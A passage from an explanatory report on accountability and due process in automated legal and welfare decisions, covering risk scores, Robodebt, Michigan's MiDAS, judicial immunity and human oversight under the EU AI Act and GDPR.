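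Idaho would not release the copyrighted booklet, about 20 pages long, that assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could review particular questions and answers, but they could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people learn the right answers in advance. Winmill ruled that the risk of undetected errors outweighed these concerns, since a court could limit disclosure to the relevant scoring pages and forbid anyone to share them.

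Loomis lost where these challengers succeeded mainly because his sentence depended less on the score. In Idaho the number set the budget, and in Houston it could be the basis for dismissal, but Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence. American sentencing hearings also don't follow the ordinary rules of evidence, so Loomis could not have the score excluded as unscientific. The result is uncomfortable because a disabled person in Idaho gained more access to the calculation behind a care budget than Loomis had to one of the calculations behind his six-year prison sentence. Under this distinction, an agency could also defend a secret score by having an official sign the decision and give one other reason.

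Winning in court hasn't guaranteed better software. A settlement gave Idaho's participants the right to inspect and copy the state's budget tools, and required the state to develop a new system. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state had still not introduced a fair system by 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### What a European company must explain

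The European Union deals with much of this through data protection law, which covers private companies as well as public bodies. The leading ruling arose after a phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The refusal came after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A national court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

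The EU's highest court then ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The court wrote in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must let her understand the decision and challenge it. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be.

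A company that wants to withhold information from a customer as a trade secret must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as review behind closed doors. Under a similar rule in Wisconsin, a judge could have examined the weights in COMPAS without publishing them. The GDPR would not have helped Loomis, because a separate EU directive covers criminal justice.

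The ruling would help Pell if her benefits agency were in Europe, because a proper explanation would reveal the averaging. But she would have to ask for it, and she might not get it until after her payments had stopped, whereas *Goldberg* requires detailed reasons in advance. Enforcement can also be slow. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the Vienna court's questions three years after that court decided to refer them.

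### From explanation to contest

An explanation is of limited use to someone who has no one to appeal to. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people need a right to contest automated decisions as well as a right to an explanation, and that lawmakers should spell out the procedure. Otherwise the organisation that made the decision can also design the complaints process. The Idaho appeals show why the details matter, since a right to object helps little if the official hearing the appeal can't change the figure.

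Computer scientists have mostly worked on a related idea called recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) traces how this work moved from explaining what would have produced a different outcome to suggesting only changes a person can realistically make. Ji objects that recourse usually takes the system's target as given.

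Pell could truthfully be told that she would owe nothing if she had earned $5,200 or less over the year. This is terrible advice, because it amounts to telling her to work less, but it is excellent evidence that the debt is wrong. Her allowance depends on weekly earnings, so a debt that depends on her yearly total must come from the wrong rule. A borrower may well want recourse, but someone whose benefit the state has wrongly cut needs a way to show that the decision was unlawful.

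### Applying Mathews to a score

Under the *Mathews* test, courts consider whether an extra safeguard would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. Suppose an agency uses a score to choose which disability benefits to cut. These benefits aren't means-tested, so *Goldberg* doesn't automatically require an oral hearing before a cut. The agency makes 1,000 cuts a year, and each wrongful cut does $3,000 of harm.

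In a well-run version of this system, 2 percent of the cuts, or 20 a year, are wrong. The letter lists the facts behind the score and how much each one counted. An official who can quickly restore the benefit reviews any objection. If this review catches half the errors, 10 remain. Oral hearings before every cut would cost $300 each. Even if they caught all 10 remaining errors, they would prevent only $30,000 of harm, or $30 per case, so the agency would probably not have to offer them.

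In a badly run version, 15 percent of the cuts are wrong, as in Idaho's higher estimate, and the letter gives only the new amount. Few people know what to object to, so review catches just 15 of the 150 errors. Suppose that disclosing the score and its inputs would raise this to 100, at a cost of $40 per case for better letters and more staff time. Uncorrected errors would fall from 135 to 50, preventing $255,000 of harm. That is $255 per case, well above the $40 cost, so disclosure is clearly due. Adding an oral hearing would still cost $300 per case and could prevent at most $150 of further harm, so on these numbers disclosure matters most.

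The calculation assumes that a court knows the error rate, but it may not if the agency keeps its system secret or never tests it. *Mathews* also gives weight to the good faith of the officials who designed the procedure, so an unknown error rate may help the agency. In Idaho, Winmill sensibly treated the many known errors in the data as a sign that there were unknown ones, and pointed out that the department had never checked how many people received too little. A court could go further and refuse to assume a low error rate unless the agency has measured it.

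The cost of finding a fault is also much lower per person when many people share it. Winmill awarded the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees for four years of work, some of which went into understanding the budget tool. No single participant could have justified that expense, but it comes to about $111 for each of the 3,600 people in the programme. A court that applied *Mathews* to one person's hearing would conclude that examining the software was too expensive, so it should count the benefit to everyone whose budget the same software calculated.

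### Are human judges any easier to challenge?

Human judges are also opaque, inconsistent and sometimes biased, which is the most serious reply to the criticisms above. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that judges have often relied on intuition to decide questions such as whether an offender needs treatment and how long supervision should last. In the war-crimes experiment described earlier, the defendant's character influenced federal judges who never mentioned it in their reasons. American courts rarely let anyone question a judge about how he or she reached a decision. COMPAS at least gives the same score to people with the same answers, while a defendant cannot count on two judges reaching the same decision.

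The reply largely answers the complaint about group statistics, because judges also use their experience of other people. It also weakens the complaint about reasons written after the result, although a score is one more influence that judges could leave out of their reasons. A court that rejected scores on these grounds alone would often be choosing untestable intuition over a testable formula.

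It does much less to excuse the other failures. An agency can tell Pell that software calculated her debt, even if human judgment is hard to explain. A hearing officer who can question a caseworker about the 26 weeks and change the figure gives her a protection that Idaho's hearing officers could not. If one judge is prejudiced, a different judge can hear the next case or the appeal, but a faulty program may supply the score in every courtroom in the state.

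Trade secrecy is the least excusable barrier to challenging a risk score. Unlike a judge's thoughts, the score's weights are already written down and can be published. A state can refuse to buy a product whose maker won't disclose them, and it may lose little by refusing. In her opinion in *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If a formula that simple is about as good, the state doesn't need a secret one, and a defendant could work through the simple one with a lawyer before the hearing.

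## How does automation erode accountability?

An agency is accountable for a decision when someone has to explain it, someone can correct it, and whoever was at fault faces consequences. If a caseworker had worked out Joan Pell's $2,600 debt by hand, Pell could ask to see the working, a supervisor could cancel the debt, and a caseworker who kept issuing false debts would eventually be dismissed. When a program produces the same figure, the caseworker can only read it off a screen, and the supervisor can't change the program. The people who decided to average Pell's earnings may have moved to other posts before her letter went out.

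Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan used systems like this in the 2010s and demanded money from very large numbers of people who did not owe it. The inquiries and lawsuits that followed documented who did what in unusual detail.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's yearly earnings as Pell's agency did, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services operated it, while the separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. In 2022 a new government set up a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, and its report made 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints Holmes's overview of how the scheme worked.

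Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and truthfully reports no income for the next 13, while on benefits. His employer tells the tax office it paid him A$26,000 that year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$200 (an invented rate), the program calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all. Robodebt also added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the debt to A$5,720. Averaging also halves his apparent income while he was working, but that doesn't reduce the debt because he received no benefits then.

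This calculation doesn't require artificial intelligence. A clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debt by following the same rule. The Social Security Act based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so the rule was unlawful before anyone coded it. Its errors were also predictable. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that experts had long known that many recipients' earnings vary over the year.

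Robodebt used automation to pursue far more cases without the checks that compliance officers had made. Before the scheme, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was only a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. From September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 automated letters a week.

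#### The recipient had to disprove the debt

The expected savings depended on replacing those officers, so the department left the checking to recipients. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without being warned that the program would then average it.

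Many people never replied, often because the letter had gone to an old address or an online account they no longer used. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent made contact. When someone didn't reply, the program averaged their earnings. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system, and the notices didn't explain the calculation.

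Shifting the burden of proof to recipients also hid Robodebt's errors. If the agency had been required to prove each debt, it would have had to look for evidence, and in many files it would have found none. When a frightened person paid off a false debt, the payment looked the same in the accounts as the recovery of a genuine overpayment.

#### The warnings

Officials had reason to doubt averaging from the beginning.

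| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary |
| December 2016 | The main welfare charities' council wrote to the minister about false debts, and the press reported many examples | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
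| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned | Human Services reworked those cases and went on averaging in the others |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November |

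The tribunal cases matter most for accountability because they show how an agency can keep using an unlawful rule for years even when appeals work as intended for the people who bring them. It can do this by correcting one file at a time, provided few people complain. Human Services could have obtained an authoritative ruling by appealing to a higher level of the tribunal, but it chose not to. First-level rulings were unpublished, so the next person with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them. When a woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department tried to end her case by recalculating the debt as zero.

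Officials also misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. When he asked in 2017 about the earlier legal advice, Social Services falsely told him that Human Services had since changed its process to meet the lawyers' concerns. He concluded in his report that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

#### Who paid

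The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement, in 2021, paid interest to some of the people affected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. The new settlement comes to A$548.5 million with legal and administrative costs, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

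The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million in compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028. People had to register to receive anything, so someone who had moved or stopped opening government letters could miss the payment for the same reason they had missed the debt notice.

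Individual officials have faced milder consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people Holmes had referred. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had approved work on the proposal as minister and later became prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence, and criminal courts can't use the key admissions people made during its investigation.

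Holmes's harshest criticism is of people, and software didn't make anyone hide legal advice. A determined government could have done much of this with clerks, but it would have needed thousands of them, and some would have phoned an employer and found that the debt was false.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and had a program decide that people had committed fraud. Its system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System or MiDAS, worked without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. Two court documents, a ruling by the Eastern District of Michigan and the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), describe how it made a finding:

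1. The program compared a claimant's records with data from employers and government agencies, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account without explaining what had raised the suspicion.
3. A logic tree, which is a fixed series of yes-or-no branches, decided whether there had been fraud.
4. The system then started collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

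One rule treated it as fraud if a claimant reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something. A woman who worked for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight would count as a fraudster. Robodebt made a similar mistake, since both programs treated earnings in one part of a period as evidence of earnings in the rest.

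Another branch led to a fraud finding if the claimant didn't return the questionnaire, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and silence is poor evidence of that, because someone who has found a new job has little reason to check an old benefits account. Whoever designed this branch replaced the question of intent with a check for a returned form. Legislatures and courts usually make such choices about the burden of proof in public.

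#### How often it was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that the state found it wrong in 93 percent of the cases it had reviewed. Multiplying the two gives almost 50,000 false accusations, but that is probably too high. The Associated Press (2017) specified that the 93 percent applies to determinations by the computer system. Another 28,000 or so findings had involved a person at some stage, and Government Technology described their error rate as lower, though still significant.

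The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when its automated system ran without human backup. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the total at about 40,000 and reports that many of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt.

A third figure, 92 percent, is the share of appeals in which the fraud finding was not affirmed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes it to a state audit. The figure could overstate the error rate across all findings, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The state's recheck of the computer's own decisions is better evidence. The auditor also found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't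 appeal in time.

#### Who was responsible

The agency divided the work so finely that no official handled a case from beginning to end. The Eastern District of Michigan explained in a later opinion that the agency's technology office led the project, one team investigated fraud, and another collected the money. Private contractors helped build the software. Claimants sued three companies and 19 individuals in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, and the court let only part of the case go ahead.

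State employees tried to blame the program, but in 2019 the federal appeals court rejected this excuse because they were the ones "implementing, overseeing and continuing" it, according to a news report in the Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019). The centre represented some of the victims. Four years later, the same court ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, in a split decision that sharply criticised the system (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). American officials can claim qualified immunity in such suits, which protects them from paying damages unless they personally violated a clearly established right. That is harder to prove when more people share a decision.

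Claimants had more success against the state itself. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), workers alleged that MiDAS had violated their due process rights under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could seek damages if state law provided no other remedy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported. It also ruled that the government's usual immunity from suit was no defence, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

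That ruling led to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began. About 3,000 people share it, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The state had already reimbursed benefits it had wrongly taken, so the settlement pays for later harm, such as foreclosures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had ended computer-only fraud decisions in August 2015, and in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) it announced that an agreement in a separate federal case would make the change binding.

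### Blaming the nearest official

Requiring a person to approve each decision, an obvious response to these scandals, may leave that person to take the blame for faults that began elsewhere. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

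One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, who believed there was too much water, shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The operators made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had put up with a clogging filter for weeks, and the instruments had given the operators misleading information. Press coverage concentrated on "human error".

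The same could happen in Pell's agency. Suppose a caseworker must approve her debt before the letter goes out. The screen shows Pell's yearly earnings and the amount due, but no weekly pay records, and the caseworker has 80 files to approve that day. If a newspaper reports the case, the agency can truthfully say that a trained official approved the debt, and can discipline that official without changing the program.

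Elish studied a few well-known accidents and how people reported them, so she can't estimate how common the pattern is. Robodebt and MiDAS don't fit it very well. Both had largely removed the official who might have taken the blame, so the failures harmed recipients first, and in Michigan the staff blamed the computer. The moral crumple zone is more of a risk in the systems that agencies build afterwards, when they require someone to sign off on decisions without giving that person any better information.

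Blaming the person nearest to an error is fair if they could have found it and had the power to do something about it. The clerk and the intern behind the two faulty American rulings described earlier chose to use AI and could have checked its output. Blaming the clerk would be less fair if the court had issued a tool that left out half the file without warning.

### Can you sue a judge who lets AI decide?

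In the United States, a litigant probably cannot sue a judge for damages for relying on AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the judge in his Nevada family case, after she denied five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips claimed the heading was there, but not in capital letters, and inferred that Parlade had relied entirely on AI and had never looked at the documents herself. This is weak evidence, since a hurried clerk or a pedantic judge might have rejected the motions for the same reason.

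American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips sued Judge Parlade and argued that a ruling made wholly by AI, "without any discretionary human thought", was not a judicial act. Judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument in August 2026 and dismissed the suit for good. She considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*). Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily qualifies as a judicial act. Phillips also cited no authority for his claim that delegating the decision left Parlade without any jurisdiction.

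Judicial immunity depends on the kind of act the judge performed, not on how much thought went into it. If a losing party could remove immunity by alleging that the judge had not really considered the case, judges would spend much of their time as defendants. According to the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), for example, this was at least Phillips's tenth federal case over alleged misconduct related to state courts, and he had won none of them.

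Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, whether a judge may lawfully hand a ruling to software, or whether someone who receives such a ruling has had due process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, the law professor Eugene Volokh notes that litigants can still appeal in the state courts, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint. An appeal can correct the ruling and a complaint can have consequences for the judge, so compensation is the only part of accountability that immunity removes.

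But both remedies work badly if nobody knows that the judge used AI, and even an appeals court may not know. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided an appeal from a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in a Texas election-law case. The court, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), was unsure whether the interview concerned the case before it. It endorsed a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", but had no record from which to tell whether AI had been used that way in this case.

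### Would software leave a better record?

Defenders of automation can reply that human officials also fall short on accountability. Officials forget, lose files and think of reasons after they decide, while a program can record every input and step.

Robodebt partly supports them. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could find the people affected and refund them, because the program had applied one known rule to everybody. The work would have been harder to redo if hundreds of compliance officers had each guessed at people's earnings. It was much harder to establish what ministers and officials had known. Holmes's inquiry heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government.

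Michigan's experience supports them less. MiDAS presumably recorded the steps it took, but Carr reports that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud findings that people challenged. An entry such as "questionnaire not returned, fraud found" fully records what the program did but contains no evidence that anyone lied.

A useful log would therefore have to cover more than the program's steps. For each decision, an agency should keep:

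- the data it used, with the source and the period the data describe;
- the version of each rule, the legal provision behind it and the name of the official who approved it;
- the result, any change an official made, and what that official had on screen at the time;
- the date of the notice and any sign that the person received it.

The first two items would expose the error in Pell's case, because an annual figure would appear next to a rule about weekly earnings. If the system is a language model, the court or agency would also need the prompt, the documents the model retrieved, its version and its exact output, since running the same request again can produce different text. It should keep the final ruling with these records. In the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, researchers had the judges' chat logs but could not tell how often the judges had adopted the output.

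An agency should keep these records for at least as long as it can claim a payment back. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for a scheme like Robodebt, which pursued people over payments from five years earlier. Judges may object that a log of their prompts would reveal private deliberations. Courts could meet most of this objection by sealing the logs and opening them only to an appeals court or a disciplinary body with a reason to look.

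#### Disclosure and audit

Logs do little good if only the agency can read them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments state on their websites that they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted the tribunal to publish first-level rulings on important points of law, which would have let later Robodebt recipients rely on earlier rulings in recipients' favour. Publishing the signals that trigger a fraud check could help people evade it, so an agency might reasonably show those only to auditors. That reason doesn't justify hiding how the agency calculates a benefit, because the calculation is supposed to apply the law.

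Holmes also suggested a public body with the power to audit automated systems for technical faults, bias and unfairness. Before Robodebt's launch, an auditor could have tested it on the case of the man with A$26,000 and found the fault in minutes. But auditors depend on honest answers, as the Ombudsman's investigation showed. The inquiry recommended a legal duty on public servants to assist the Ombudsman, standards for documenting important decisions, and a rule that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation must accompany it to Cabinet. Software logs could not replace these records of what officials decided and what legal advice they received.

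#### Who should be liable

Allens Hub (2023), a research centre that made a submission to the inquiry, argued that the burden of proof should clearly lie with the body that makes the decision. Under such a rule, if someone didn't answer the agency's letter, the agency would have to obtain the payslips itself or give up the claim. This would cost money, and some people who were overpaid would keep what they received. The agency could limit the loss by concentrating on the largest discrepancies, as it had before Robodebt.

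Compensation rules also affect accountability. Suppose an agency wrongly collects A$2,000 from each of 100,000 people, and 5,000 of them appeal and win. If it repays only those 5,000, it returns A$10 million and keeps A$190 million. If a single final ruling against the agency's method required it to recheck every debt based on that method, it would have to return all A$200 million. It would still only break even, so the law would need to add interest or a fixed sum per person for false debts to cost the agency money.

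The agency should owe this money no matter who wrote the code, because claimants cannot work out which of several contractors made a mistake. The agency could then recover its losses from a contractor that departed from its instructions or hid a fault. A contractor that faithfully coded an unlawful rule would usually, and rightly, owe nothing, because the agency chose the rule. Personal penalties should fall on officials who hide a known fault, as two did over Robodebt, and not on caseworkers who could not have seen it.

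American courts have not yet settled how far to hold the makers of language models responsible. After a lawyer filed a brief with AI-generated errors, court officials referred her for discipline, and she brought a suit that included product-liability claims against OpenAI. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the judge found the officials immune and declined to take up the state-law claims against OpenAI.

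## What do human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop mean in legal decisions?

An agency that wants to avoid another Robodebt can require a caseworker's approval for every debt notice, have an official watch the system and stop it if something looks wrong, or decide not to use the software at all. All three count as human oversight, but they give different people different powers and catch different mistakes. Having a person review every case can lead to more wrong decisions than using the software alone.

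### In the loop, on the loop and in command

An expert group set up by the European Commission distinguished human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop in April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) presents the group's work, and its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper from the same day, defines the terms in a footnote. The guidelines are not legally binding, but lawyers still use the terms.

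Human-in-the-loop means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. In a court, a judge would have to approve each ruling that a language model drafts, so no ruling could be issued while the judge was absent. The policy paper says that intervening in every cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable".

Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene in the system's design and monitor it once it runs. Many European courts issue payment orders, which a creditor can enforce unless the debtor objects in time. Suppose software issues 3,000 of these a day while an official watches the totals. At noon she notices that one lender has filed 900 claims with the same contract date, and she halts the run. If the software posts each order immediately, halting it doesn't help the people whose orders went out that morning. A court that relies on a monitor should therefore probably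 hold the orders for a day or two before posting them.

Human-in-command is the power to oversee the whole system, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. A ministry uses this power when it decides whether to buy the software, which cases to give it and how much discretion to leave to officials. Australia's government used it when it stopped relying on averaging alone for Robodebt. The tribunal members who cancelled individual debts had no power to end that practice.

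Lawyers don't all define these terms the same way. In *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, a master's thesis on civil courts, Deputat (2025) describes a judge who approves a complete AI draft as on the loop, and reserves "in the loop" for a judge who assesses the evidence and helps write the decision. The expert group's definition would put the approving judge in the loop, because nothing takes effect until the judge acts. It is clearer to use the labels only for when a person acts, and to ask separately whether that person can really change the result. Deputat's distinction still matters, because a judge who writes a ruling has to think about the evidence, while one who approves a draft may not.

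### Review after the event

An appeal also puts a human in charge, but only after the decision takes effect, and usually only if the person harmed comes forward. Deputat reports that the legal scholars Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert use the term "human-out-of-the-loop" for this arrangement, in which the system decides alone and a person reviews the decision on request.

The person appealing often knows things that no official does. Joan Pell knows which weeks she worked, and with $2,600 at stake she has good reason to explain it. But to appeal, she has to open the letter, suspect a mistake, meet the deadline and cope with the procedure. Many Robodebt recipients never replied. Appeals also miss most errors in people's favour, because someone who receives $50 a week too much has little reason to complain. That person may then face a debt when the agency notices years later.

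### What Article 14 requires, ability by ability

The AI Act's main rule on oversight is Article 14, which will apply to court and benefits systems from December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the court or agency to carry out. Either way, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

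They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. If a model that drafts benefit rulings often confuses yearly and weekly income, the judge needs to know that before reading the draft on Pell's appeal, because a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't be enough to direct the judge to the income figures.

They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. This is the weakest of the five, since a provider might claim to satisfy it with a banner on the screen, and a judge who knows about the tendency can still give in to it when tired.

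Human reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly. An overpayment score of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance that the claimant was overpaid. If 30 of every 100 people with that score were overpaid, the chance is 30 percent, and a caseworker who sees only the 8 will probably overestimate it.

The people overseeing the system must be able to decide, in any particular case, not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A deployer can undermine this power without removing it. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a two-page memo and a supervisor's approval, a caseworker with 80 files will reject very few recommendations.

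Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". A machine tool is safe once its blade stops turning, but a halted benefits system should keep making existing payments while staff investigate, because cutting off everyone's income would be worse than many of the faults the halt might prevent.

Deputat cites the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who finds both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight in Article 14. The power to override fits the first, and the stop button fits the second. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law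 considers it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

#### Can anyone check that oversight works?

A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets out the duties of the court or agency. Overseers must have training, authority and "the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

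In a chapter described by Leiden University (2026), Fink groups the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment. She warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a list by Sarah Sterz and colleagues that also includes the overseer's state of mind. An effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which fatigue can impair) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well but barely addresses fatigue and motivation, which depend mostly on how the agency organises the work.

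Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline grades or looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The workshops were small and didn't involve legal decisions, but an agency that requires its staff to check everything should expect some of the same frustration.

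A regulator can easily confirm that an agency assigned and trained a reviewer, but will find it much harder to establish that the reviewer would catch a bad decision. Bauer (2026) makes this point in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* and argues that Article 14 requires an ability to override, which a human's presence alone does not prove. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the distinction is sound. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well the oversight works. A checklist can't distinguish a careful caseworker from one who approves everything. An agency could tell them apart by planting files with known errors among the ordinary ones, provided it stops the resulting decisions before they reach a claimant.

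### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers simple programs as well as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Germany's automated tax assessments rely on such a national law. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

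Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, an agency could avoid it by having an employee approve every output without review. The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines issued in 2018, which Deputat quotes. Under the guidelines, oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

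In Pell's case, a caseworker who saw only her yearly earnings and the $2,600 figure would probably fail this test, so the law would treat the debt as fully automated. In Europe, that would help her only if no statute authorised the automation or if the statute's safeguards were inadequate. If the caseworker had her weekly pay records and misread them, the decision would be human, so Article 22 would not protect her and she would have to rely on an ordinary appeal.

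#### When a score is the decision

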